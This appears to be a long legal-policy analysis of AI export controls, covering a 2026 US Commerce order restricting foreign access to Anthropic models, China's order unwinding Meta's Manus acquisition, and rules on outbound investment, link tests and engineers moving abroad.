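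To apply either provision, Commerce has to show that the model is something export law can control and that letting a person use it counts as exporting it. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some item. Model weights fit this reasonably well. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter doesn't identify which items the models are necessary for. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word had nothing to do with AI.

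Showing that use is export is even harder. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the servers and only text crosses the border. When a foreigner in San Francisco uses it, Commerce has to rely on the deemed export rule, which covers only a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Three BIS opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the same conclusion and are still on the agency's website.

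Giving Anthropic employees direct access to the weights is probably a release, because the weights are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein notes that a control on those employees could keep researchers away from the model when the company needs them to fix it.

Commerce's best reply is probably the risk of distillation. If a customer can build a copy of the model from enough of its answers, selling those answers might amount to releasing the model a little at a time. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way, which helps Commerce's case.

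The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can recover something like the source from the object code, though slowly and with difficulty, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. If an American company may give a foreigner in Boston an entire working program without making a deemed export, it is hard to see why giving the same person a few of a model's answers should count as one.

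The analogy is less helpful for users abroad, because emailing object code to Paris is an export. But the recipient in Paris then has a program to run, while a Fable 5 user has only text. Nobody can distil a useful rival model from a single reply either, though a customer with ten million replies might learn a lot from them. The distillation argument therefore supports limits on bulk use much better than it supports a licence requirement for every foreign user.

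Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a theory that avoids this problem by focusing on the model's replies. Export law controls some equipment and software for cyberattacks, along with the information necessary to develop or use them. If a model gives a foreign user that information, the reply might be controlled technology, and the provider has clearly released it to that user. For example, if the model tells someone abroad how to build a controlled hacking tool, the provider would be in the same position as an engineer who emailed the instructions.

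This theory is probably the strongest legal basis for controlling a hosted model, but it would justify a much narrower order. Most replies have nothing to do with weapons or hacking tools, and a developer could comply by filtering the ones that do, without checking users' nationality. To justify cutting off all foreigners, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous replies from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter names the models but doesn't mention their outputs, and that replies nobody has requested yet may be only "potential access". The theory would also apply to any other model that can give the same replies, so officials would have trouble explaining why they restricted only one company.

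Anthropic might be able to rely on the exemption for software that its maker has distributed widely, but it is hard to say that Anthropic has distributed the model to users if, as it also argues, they never receive it. Commerce would not obviously do better with another statute. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred the Treasury from using the underlying emergency powers to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

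On balance, the order's legal basis was weak for ordinary users and much stronger for employees who could copy the weights. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before the text of the letter was public. The Harvard Law Review essay, published after the text came out, describes the legal backing as novel and uncertain.

### The lawsuit and the bills in Congress

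Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the legal question is still open.

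Officials can therefore threaten to send another such letter, and the threat may be enough to make companies comply. If the government can restrict access by asking, it has little reason to define carefully what counts as an export. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government's voluntary pre-release testing. HSF Kramer cites reports that OpenAI limited the initial launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations at the administration's request.

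A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle part of the question. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, five months before the order, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still before the Senate's banking committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce needed more authority, but this is modest evidence because legislators sometimes pass bills merely to remove doubt, and courts rarely infer much from a bill that hasn't become law.

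The Senate has its own, much narrower *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The two versions would treat a model like Fable 5 very differently.

| | June 2026 order | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Two named models | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the control list |
| Users | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of a few countries, including China |
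| Type of access | Any use, as Anthropic understood it | Any network connection from somewhere other than the item's location | Rented cloud infrastructure, used from outside the US |
| Could a Canadian's chat with Fable 5 need a licence? | Yes | Yes, if the Secretary finds a serious risk | No |

During the House debate, Representative Baumgartner described the bill as covering "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That limit is in the Senate version but not the House text, so some members may have voted for a broader power than they intended. The House text also covers access that a provider allows through negligence, which would give providers a strong reason to collect passports or turn foreigners away before BIS asked them to do anything.

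Under the Senate bill, a Chinese company might need a licence to train a model on rented American chips, but its staff could still chat with Fable 5. A lighter proposal, described in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Commerce would learn only what the companies noticed and chose to report, but honest customers wouldn't have to prove their citizenship.

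### Custody of the weights or use of the model

China's draft of October 2026 focuses on who holds the technology. Installing a restricted model on a server abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, a website, an app or an online software service would not. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, so the ministry may have considered a wider rule before choosing this one.

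A Chinese company can easily apply this test because it knows where it has installed its weights and doesn't need to know its users' nationalities. The one remaining ambiguity is in two entries on the list, which concern models that companies train on sensitive data and then offer as a service. The ministry should confirm that foreigners may still use those services.

A rule about who holds a model's weights mainly protects a technical lead, because a foreign rival that gets the weights can study and modify them. It does little to stop a foreign attacker who only wants the model's answers. Reddie argues that this is why regulators are focusing more on how people use AI than on who possesses it.

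An export rule is a poor way to prevent misuse. A criminal in Ohio could have used the Fable 5 bypass as easily as one in Moscow, but Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners. A foreign intelligence officer could also have opened an account through an American front company. A safety rule that applied to every user would cover both, and developers could comply by testing their models and filtering dangerous requests. Congress had not passed such a law by June, which helps explain why officials worried about a model already in public use turned to export controls.

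If a domestic safety law is in place, a government could generally leave hosted access out of its export rules, with two reasonable exceptions. It could bar named foreign organisations from using the most capable models, since providers can check their business customers against a published list. It could also require a licence to sell answers in bulk to a foreign company that intends to train a rival model. Providers can count the answers each account receives, but a determined copier can spread its requests over thousands of accounts, so providers should have a duty to look for and report such copying, but not to prevent all of it.

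### Open releases and transfers within a company

Publishing a model's weights transfers them to the whole world at once, so a government that wants to review open-weight models must do so before release. Reddie notes that the American control on model weights exempted open models because nobody can contain them once they are public. This is a good reason to exempt later downloads from review, but not the initial release of a model that could do serious harm.

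The rule also needs to define publication. If anyone can download a model, the developer has clearly published it. If the developer approves each applicant, it is choosing who gets the model, so the government could reasonably treat each approval as a separate transfer.

An exemption for published models could let a laboratory publish one version of a model and then give a foreign customer a more capable one under the same name without review. To show that a customer received the published version, a developer can record a hash of each published file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and compare it with the hash of the customer's file. Identical files produce identical hashes, and changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different hash.

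Sharing code within a corporate group is a much more frequent kind of transfer. Suppose a laboratory has 50 engineers abroad who each download code from its shared repository ten times a day. If every download were an export, the company would make more than 100,000 exports a year, and no ministry could review them individually. Governments already avoid this problem for other technologies. US rules let American companies share encryption technology with most of their foreign subsidiaries for internal use without a licence, and the EU has a general authorisation for some software and technology that companies send to their own subsidiaries.

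A similar rule for AI could treat a foreign subsidiary as part of the company while the parent controls it. The parent would file one notice naming the subsidiaries with access to restricted technology, and would need a licence before selling one of them or letting an outside investor take control of it.

This approach leaves two risks. The host government can order the subsidiary to hand over anything it holds, and founders can copy everything to a foreign subsidiary and then gradually move the business there. To reduce these risks, legislators could exclude certain countries from the exemption and require a separate licence for the unreleased weights of leading models, since far fewer employees need access to the weights than to the code.

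Companies can verify most of their compliance from repository logs, which record who downloaded which files and when, but they can't verify what engineers tell each other on video calls. A rule that treated every technical conversation as a separate transfer would be impossible to follow, and officials could then choose which companies to punish.

### Foreign servers and custom models

Developers often put copies of their models in other countries to answer local customers faster or to use spare chips there. The test in China's draft is location, which is easy to check but a crude measure of risk. A model on the developer's own guarded servers in Singapore is much less exposed than one the developer has installed on a customer's machine across the street.

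A more precise rule would depend on who can copy the weights in readable form. The United States already uses a similar test for stored data. Sending encrypted technology abroad generally isn't an export if only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it, and if nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, including China and Russia. A company could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland without making an export.

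This test is harder to apply to running the model there, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate anything. Some newer chips keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor and produce a signed record of the software they are running. With these chips, a developer in another country can check that the cloud company's staff have no ordinary way to read the weights.

The developer can also limit how much data leaves the servers. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second. If its connection were capped at that rate, a thief would need more than nine months to extract a one-terabyte file of weights. A thief who controlled 100 such servers could do it in about three days, but only by using all of their capacity, so customers would stop getting answers and notice.

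A legislator could let companies use servers abroad without a licence if they keep the decryption keys, limit outgoing traffic and retain records proving they have done so. These measures would not stop a host government that seized the servers and had enough time and skill to attack the hardware, so the legislator could still require a licence for a few named countries.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a client's examples, raises a different problem because it creates a new model. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a restricted model for a foreign bank on its records of past fraud. If the bank uses the fine-tuned model over the internet, it gets a better fraud detector but can't copy the model, so a custody rule wouldn't require a licence. If the laboratory delivers the fine-tuned weights, the bank effectively gets the restricted model too, so the laboratory should need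 the same licence as for delivering the original.

Some laboratories deliver only an adapter, a small file that records the changes from fine-tuning and is useless without the original model. Sending a client an adapter transfers very little if the original is closed, but it lets the client assemble the fine-tuned model if they can download the original for free. Under the rule, reviewers should assess the adapter together with whatever the client already has.

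The custody line misses some hosted work that a government might reasonably want to know about. For example, a laboratory could train a hosted model to find flaws in the control systems of power stations, giving the foreign client a dangerous ability without the client holding the weights. The laboratory's engineers might also teach the client's staff their training method, which the client could then use on other models. Legislators could treat this teaching as a transfer of know-how, as China already does with technical services.

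A laboratory can verify which files it delivered and test a model's dangerous abilities before and after fine-tuning, but it can't verify what the client will eventually do with the model. A fair rule would require the laboratory to run those tests, ask the client about its purpose, and keep the answers. It would punish the laboratory for ignoring obvious warning signs, but not if the client lied convincingly.

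## Deciding when a company that has moved abroad is still covered

If a company moves abroad and its owners later sell it, the seller and the buyer may both be foreign, and no files need to cross the original country's border. That country's government can review the sale only if some connection remains. A link test is a rule for deciding whether a company or technology is connected closely enough to a country for that country to review it. China had not published such a test when it ordered Meta to give up Manus, so lawyers have had to infer one from Manus's history.

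### The Manus case by date

A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for the legal directory Chambers, traces Manus to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company founded in April 2022. According to the Wall Street Journal, its engineers developed the early version of the product. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was set up in about 2023, well before the business moved. Press reports also mention a holding company in the Cayman Islands, but public records don't confirm its name.

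Chinese start-ups had used offshore companies like these for decades to raise foreign money, so the founders had little reason to worry in 2023. China's investment review measures already covered indirect purchases, so a careful lawyer could have warned them that selling an offshore parent might count as selling its Chinese subsidiary. But the measures didn't specify whether this still applied after the subsidiary closed.

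In April and May 2025, soon after Manus launched, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, and one of its partners joined the board. Manus has confirmed both facts, but the company's valuation of about $500 million comes from press reports. Benchmark could have read the US outbound investment rule, which had restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January. It also had to consider China's definition of "actual control". Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that an investor with less than half the shares can have control if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A lead investor with a board seat might meet that definition, but no published decision showed how officials applied it.

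Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. China's list of export-restricted technologies, revised that July, had no specific entry for large language models, generative AI or AI agents, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026). The nearest entries concerned recommendation algorithms and speech technology designed for Chinese and minority languages. Manus's lawyers could therefore have reasonably advised that the software needed no export licence, though moving sensitive data or the Beijing company's assets might still have required separate filings.

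On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta and would continue to operate from Singapore. By then it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and it reported annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain after the sale, according to Fortune (2025). The only published prices come from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported more than $2 billion and Axios about $2.5 billion, while Meta's lawyers, in Davis Polk's *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*, state only that the parties did not disclose the terms. Zhou calls the acquisition "proposed", but O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that it closed in December, which seems more likely because Meta had already integrated the business.

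At this point the parties knew that China could review indirect purchases of companies with important technology, but they had to guess whether a company with its headquarters and staff abroad was still covered. The measures allow parties to consult the review office before filing, so they could have asked, though they might not have received a useful answer.

On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM announced that it would assess the deal under the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. From then on, Meta knew it might have to return the company it was integrating. But MOFCOM did not name the foreign investment security review, which turned out to be the decisive law, though officials may have meant to include it under mergers. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* reports that many lawyers expected export controls instead.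 By late March the press was reporting travel limits on some executives, so the parties could see that the investigation was serious.

On 27 April, the NDRC's review office published a single sentence prohibiting the acquisition and ordering the parties to undo it. Officials gave no reasons and didn't identify the companies, assets or technology that concerned them. The parties may have learned more in private, but another start-up in Singapore could learn only that moving there had not protected Manus.

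Meta cut off Manus staff from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August, Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would delete data that some of them had created since 29 December, the day it announced the sale. Stanciuc's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (2026) reports that users had until 24 August to download their work and could restore it from the next day. Manus then resumed independent operations under its original founders, according to TechNode. Customers had no way to know in December that their files depended on a Chinese investment review.

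### How a sale in Singapore became foreign investment in China

China's Foreign Investment Law defines foreign investment as investment activity by a foreign investor in China, "directly or indirectly". The review measures use the same words and list the purchase of a "domestic enterprise's" shares or assets as one example. If Meta had bought a Singapore holding company that owned a working laboratory in Beijing, it would have gained control of the laboratory without buying any shares in a Chinese company. This is an indirect investment in the ordinary sense, and many countries review such purchases.

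Manus was a harder case because it had closed most or all of its Chinese business before the sale. Morgan Lewis reports that the original Chinese company had been dissolved, but Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* suggests that Beijing may argue Manus still has some presence in China. If a Chinese subsidiary remained, Meta had indirectly bought it, and officials needed no new legal theory to review the sale. If not, they must have treated the sale as an investment in China because engineers had developed the technology there.

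The Chambers lawyer offers a version of the second theory, in which officials treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter. In this view, the research connected the deal to China, and the sale triggered the review because it put an American company in control. The lawyer cites the decision's wording, which in the usual English translation prohibits the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" and doesn't mention shares in any company. O'Melveny also takes the word "project" as a sign that officials were looking beyond corporate structure.

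This may put too much weight on the word "project". The English version from Xinhua, the state news agency, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), refers to "the Manus acquisition project", meaning the deal and not the technology. The NDRC also uses "project" for ordinary outbound investments. The outcome is better evidence for the origin theory than the word, because officials applied the law to a company that had visibly moved its headquarters and team. But they could have done so because of a remaining Chinese subsidiary that the public doesn't know about.

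The choice of theory matters to every start-up that has already left China. If officials can review a sale only when the company still has a Chinese subsidiary, founders can close that subsidiary, obtain any permits for the technology and be reasonably sure that China can't review a later sale. If Chinese origin is enough, founders can't rule out a review even after taking those steps.

Meta might have tested the theory by refusing to comply, since neither it nor Manus was based in China, but according to Stanciuc it didn't contest the order. Morgan Lewis argues that China's power to enforce such an order depends on what the parties still have there, such as revenue, suppliers, staff or family. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad. If a buyer had no Chinese business and the founders had no relatives in China, they would have much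 less to lose by refusing. This gives founders who leave a perverse incentive to cut their ties with China, because those who keep close ties are the easiest to punish.

### Why officials used investment review

China's export list had no entry that clearly covered Manus. Even if it had, officials would have had to show that someone had sent a listed technology out of China. That would probably have happened during the company's move abroad in mid-2025, months before Meta was involved. Officials could have punished that export, but O'Melveny points out that neither export controls nor data rules would have let them reverse the change of ownership.

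China's market regulator could have stopped the deal under merger control rules, which let it review deals too small to require a filing. But it would have needed evidence that the deal harmed competition, and it would have had to publish a decision explaining its reasons. The investment review measures were clearly the most convenient law for officials, because they use broad phrases instead of a list of items and let officials order the parties to return things to how they were before the investment.

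The vagueness that made this convenient also makes it difficult for companies to plan. China's draft export list of October 2026 would add AI agents, so officials might be able to stop a similar company's technology at the border next time. But listing a technology wouldn't make the investment review any more predictable, because the two laws apply separately.

### The Chinese justification and its critics

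Morgan Lewis suggests that officials wanted to protect the review's credibility. If Meta had bought the Beijing company in early 2025, it would probably have had to file for review. If founders can avoid filing by moving to Singapore six months before a sale, companies with good lawyers will do so, and only careless ones will face review. Trivium China makes a similar point about more important start-ups, asking what would stop DeepSeek from leaving too.

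This is the strongest argument for continuing to cover a company after it moves abroad. For a similar reason, tax authorities sometimes ignore a transaction whose only purpose is to avoid tax. But the argument justifies reviewing companies that move in order to sell, not a permanent claim over anything engineers once built in China. A company that moved to find customers and stayed abroad for five years hasn't evaded a review in any useful sense.

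Zhou thinks officials were also concerned about Manus's technology, its data and, perhaps most importantly, China's competitive position. The Chambers lawyer repeats the complaint that Manus used Chinese resources and cashed in abroad, and describes the order as partly a way to protect Chinese industry. In the lawyer's view, an American giant might buy Manus for its product or to remove a competitor, and China would lose a promising company either way.

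This honestly describes what officials may want, but it is a poor reason for a security review because the product could be harmless. Outsiders also don't know how much of Manus's capability was Chinese. Geopolitechs notes that developers argued from the start about how much Manus relied on other companies' models and how much was its own innovation. If Manus mainly connected foreign models to useful tools, its move took some valuable engineering out of China but not the underlying models.

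Critics mostly object that the boundary is unclear. The Chambers lawyer, who is broadly sympathetic to the decision, concedes that nobody can say in advance how much connection is enough to keep a company covered. Trivium China warns that this uncertainty may drive founders away. Officials could answer much of this criticism by publishing which connections count and for how long, while keeping the power to review evasive moves.

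### Caught between Beijing and Washington

American investors have their own reasons to want a start-up out of China. Morgan Lewis describes how the US outbound investment rule affects start-ups through their investors. Pension funds and other institutions worry about exposure to China, so they press the venture funds they invest in, which then ask start-ups to restructure. A fund may require a start-up to move key staff abroad, close its Chinese company and stop serving Chinese customers, for example by blocking Chinese internet addresses and removing the Chinese-language version of its product. It may also require the start-up to buy back the fund's shares if a regulator intervenes.

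Each of these steps helps the fund show Washington that the company is no longer Chinese. But Chinese officials may see the same steps as a plan to take technology out of China. The start-up can't solve the problem by taking fewer steps, because a company that keeps its Chinese staff and customers is harder for Americans to invest in.

Some invented figures show how little restructuring may achieve. Suppose a start-up that stays mostly in China has a 90% chance of clearing Chinese review but only a 30% chance of satisfying American rules. If the decisions are independent, its chance of clearing both is 27%. If a complete move to Singapore reverses those odds, its chance is still 27%. A partial move that gives it 60% on each side raises the chance to 36%. The founders may spend a year on a complete move and be no more likely to clear both, because Chinese review has replaced American rules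 as the likelier obstacle.

Morgan Lewis also describes how Chinese enforcement could influence American enforcement. Before April, investors could argue that a company like Manus had left China and that the American rule no longer applied. When China ordered the sale undone, it showed that it still had authority over the company, and American officials might take this as evidence that the company was still Chinese.

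The loop is a political risk but, so far, a weaker legal one. The current US rule treats a company as Chinese mainly if it is organised or headquartered in China, does business principally there, or is at least half owned by Chinese people and companies. A Chinese order over a Singapore company doesn't meet any of these tests by itself. If a future US rule instead covered companies subject to Chinese direction or control, the Manus order would be much better evidence, and restructured companies would have good reason to worry.

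Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) warns that undoing a restructuring in China's favour may require an export licence from another country. For example, if engineers in California had improved a start-up's controlled code, sending the improved version back to Beijing could count as an export from the United States, which the US government could forbid even if China had ordered it.

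This can happen even between governments that aren't rivals. In 2001, the American companies General Electric and Honeywell wanted to merge. The US Justice Department required only limited divestitures, but the European Commission blocked the merger because it expected harm to competition in Europe. The companies had made European approval a condition of closing, so they could drop the deal without having to separate businesses they had already combined. A similar condition could have spared Meta, Manus and their customers considerable trouble, but it would not have saved the sale. A buyer that agrees to such a condition may also have to wait indefinitely if officials don't answer.

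Governments could reduce the conflict by giving a departing company a document confirming that they no longer claim authority over it. An American fund could then show Treasury that China had released the company, and a later buyer would know that Beijing couldn't reassert its authority. The document would remove the evidence that keeps the feedback loop going, though it wouldn't bind Washington.

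### China's outbound investment regulation

China's premier signed a new outbound investment regulation on 5 May 2026, eight days after the Manus decision, and it took effect on 1 July. The decision was therefore not based on the regulation, but a similar move to Singapore would now be subject to it.

Whether China's outbound investment regulation covers a deal depends mainly on where the investor is. *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, in English translation, defines investors as enterprises, other organisations and individual residents in China. Outbound investment includes contributing assets or equity to acquire ownership, control or similar rights in a foreign company, directly or indirectly. A founder living in Beijing who gives a new Singapore company some code in exchange for shares has probably made an outbound investment, which officials can review on security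 grounds.

The important change is that the new rules also cover individuals. The older rules applied to enterprises, so a founder could argue that they did not cover a personal shareholding abroad. Caixin's *China’s Draft Outbound Investment Rules Target Individuals, Tighten Oversight* (2026) reports that the NDRC's August draft of the more detailed measures also covers individuals.

Reviewing the move is better than reviewing a sale months or years later. Before the founder contributes the code, the technology is still in China, no foreign buyer has paid for it, and no customers have built their work on the combined business. Officials can refuse or attach conditions without reversing anything, and founders who get an answer then can still decide to stay.

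A company may face another review even after its move abroad is cleared. The regulation also covers the transfer or disposal of assets connected with an outbound investment, and the management of money reinvested from an earlier one. Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) concludes that selling an overseas subsidiary can trigger a new security review. A founder who properly declared a move to Singapore in 2026 might therefore face another review when selling the company in 2032, and the text of the regulation sets no date after which the founder is free from review.

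Morrison Foerster warns that officials may also use the regulation to examine past restructurings, which would affect companies that moved before July 2026. The regulation doesn't expressly let officials treat a series of steps as one arrangement, although Morrison Foerster reads it that way. The closest it comes is the phrase "directly or indirectly" and the provision on reinvestment. Officials could interpret those words broadly, but a company could reasonably argue that a move completed in 2024 was lawful if it met the rules of the time.

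Ordinary licensing is easier to assess. According to Morgan Lewis, a foreign company that pays royalties for Chinese technology without receiving or giving any ownership generally falls outside the investment rules. Export controls may apply instead if the technology is restricted or the Chinese company sends engineers to help with it.

The fines seem small beside the possible gain from a sale. An investor who makes a prohibited investment and ignores an order to stop can be fined 0.5% to 1% of the amount invested. If a founder contributed code worth $5 million on paper, the maximum fine would be $50,000. The more serious risks are that the government will confiscate the founder's illegal gains, order the founder to sell the foreign shares, or ban the founder from investing abroad for one to three years. The regulation also lets officials take countermeasures against organisations that help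 carry out foreign restrictions they consider discriminatory. That might arguably include an American fund that made a start-up leave China to satisfy Washington, so the investor as well as the founder could be caught between the two governments' demands.

The detailed NDRC measures took effect on 1 December 2026. According to Global Times' *China's revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026), investments in sensitive countries or sectors require approval, while others require only a filing. Local companies file with the NDRC for projects of $300 million or more and with provincial authorities for smaller ones. The newspaper's examples of sensitive sectors are weapons development and cross-border water resources, and don't include AI. So a small AI start-up might only need to file with its province, but it could still face a separate security review. Li (2026),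 a lawyer in Beijing, says two key challenges under the regulation are that the line between approval and filing is blurred and that security reviews are subjective.

### Comparing link tests

With a useful link test, founders would know in advance whether a country can review their company, and the test would be hard to avoid without actually leaving that country, but no single test meets both criteria.

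| Link test | Can a company check it before signing? | How it can escape | Manus just before the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Yes, from a public register | Form a new company abroad | Not covered |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Usually | Move senior managers or put the shares in a founder's own name | Probably not covered |
| Ownership share | Yes, if it knows who owns the shares | Sell shares or hide the real owner | Unclear |
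| Local sales | Yes, from its accounts | Stop serving the country | Probably not covered |
| Where engineers built the technology | Often not | Rewrite it, or start abroad | Covered |
| Public funding | Yes, from its grant contracts | Refuse the grant | Covered only if it took grants |
| Any connection within the last two years | Yes, if it can prove when it left | Wait | Covered |

Place of incorporation is the easiest test to apply and also the easiest to escape. Founders can register a company in Singapore within days while every engineer remains in Beijing, so a government that relied on this test would mostly review companies whose owners hadn't thought of registering elsewhere.

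The US remote-computing rule of November 2026 covers companies based on where they are headquartered. It requires licences for advanced chips that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or, according to Morrison Foerster, in Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese technology company can't avoid it by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

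The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 such chips. Running at 40% of full speed, they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations. Providers must add up the processing performance of data centres that share work as a single system, so they cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large customer's chips among several buildings.

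This test is reasonably clear for a provider, which can ask a customer where its headquarters and parent are. But the provider has to ask again if circumstances change, because the rule also covers chips switched to a restricted use after they arrive. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

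The test would probably have missed Manus, because the company had its headquarters in Singapore and a founder who owns shares personally is not a parent company. The same rule partly makes up for this by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries, mainly because of the risk of diversion to China. It exempts qualifying companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent. Manus might therefore have qualified for the exemption while Meta owned it and would have lost it after the separation, even though its engineers and product stayed the same.

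Ownership share tracks who profits from a company, but an ordinary funding round can change whether the company is covered. If a founder owns 60% and the company sells new investors a 20% stake in each of two rounds, the founder ends up with 60% × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 38%, but may still run the company and choose most of its directors. A rule also has to specify whether officials multiply the percentages or follow control when someone owns a company through other companies. A founder who owns 60% of a Cayman company that owns 60% of the Singapore one has an economic share of only 36% but controls both.

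Local sales are a clearer test. The European Commission could review General Electric's merger because the two companies together had worldwide turnover above €5 billion and each had more than €250 million in Europe, figures any accountant could check. TikTok's link to the United States was also easy to see. Its Chinese-controlled owner, ByteDance, had bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017, and TikTok later had about 170 million American users. When American officials ordered ByteDance to sell the American business, they did not have to argue about where engineers had written the first version. But sales measure a company's effect on a market, and they are almost irrelevant to a government worried about losing technology, because the most sensitive laboratory in the country could have no customers.

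The origin of the technology is closer to what such a government cares about, but it is also the hardest connection to measure. If a company rewrites a random 5% of its code each month, 54% of the original code remains after one year and 29% after two. Officials could set a limit on the remaining share, but a short piece of old code may matter more than everything written since. Origin is even harder to measure for trained models, because data from one country and methods from another both affect the same weights.

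American export law has tried to measure a product's origin by value. It usually doesn't cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for the most restricted destinations. This works tolerably well for a machine with an American engine, but a start-up can't reliably price half of an AI agent. The November rule has no such allowance for the chips it covers.

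The origin test is much clearer when it is based on public funding, as it is in Israel. A company that accepts research grants from the Israel Innovation Authority generally needs approval to transfer the resulting know-how abroad and may have to repay up to six times the grant, plus interest. Founders know this when they are offered the money, and they can refuse it. A funding test does not cover privately funded laboratories, which may be the most advanced. It also has to exclude general benefits such as a university education, or almost every founder would count as publicly funded.

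A time limit can make any of these tests more predictable. Britain's Takeover Code protects shareholders when someone bids for their company. It now generally covers a British company for two years after its shares leave a British stock exchange, down from ten. A similar limit for AI companies would have covered Manus, which moved only about six months before its sale. If Manus had waited until the second half of 2027 to sell, the rules would no longer have covered it, but competitors would also have had two years to catch up with the technology it took.

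Companies could get around a time limit by agreeing on a sale privately and signing the papers the day after the limit expires. A rule should therefore treat as a sale any promise, option or loan that gives a buyer control during the two years. The two years should begin only when the company has filed a notice of departure and stopped its main research in the country, so a company that keeps 50 engineers in Beijing would not count as having left, even if its directors meet in Singapore.

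Two years may be too short for unreleased weights or methods that remain ahead of everyone else's. But a government worried about those should review them before the company leaves, because it can't recover them when the company is sold. If officials refuse, the founders know before they leave that they can't take the technology with them. If officials approve the move, they should exempt the company from later reviews once the two years are over, unless it lied in its application or takes new sensitive technology out of the country. Founders would then have less reason to leave China before building anything, since they could develop a product there and still know when they would be free to sell it.

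## Writing rules for engineers and founders who move abroad

A limit on how long a country can review a company after it moves abroad doesn't help with engineers who resign. They can join a foreign rival without selling shares or moving servers, and what they know may be worth more to the rival than their old employer's code. A government that wants to regulate such moves has to decide how much of an engineer's knowledge it can fairly restrict.

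### What engineers take with them

Files are the easiest case. If an engineer copies source code, weights or internal documents, trade secret law in most countries already applies, whether the new employer is foreign or domestic. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had uploaded thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while pursuing start-up work in China. Uploads leave records that prosecutors can show a jury, but prosecutors rarely have such records when an engineer takes only what they remember.

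Engineers also remember specific know-how, such as the steps that keep a training run stable across 10,000 chips. If a control list covers that technique, explaining it to a foreign employer is generally an export, even if the engineer shares no documents. But nobody records what a new colleague says at a whiteboard, so officials may not learn of the export until the employer releases a product, if they learn of it at all.

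General skill is the judgement that lets someone debug a failing run or choose which experiments to pay for. Existing law mostly doesn't restrict it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, any conditions a judge puts on someone's new job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". An appeals court applied a looser standard in 1995, when it upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for about five months on the theory that the manager couldn't help using PepsiCo's plans. California courts reject that theory, and state law voids most agreements not to join a competitor.

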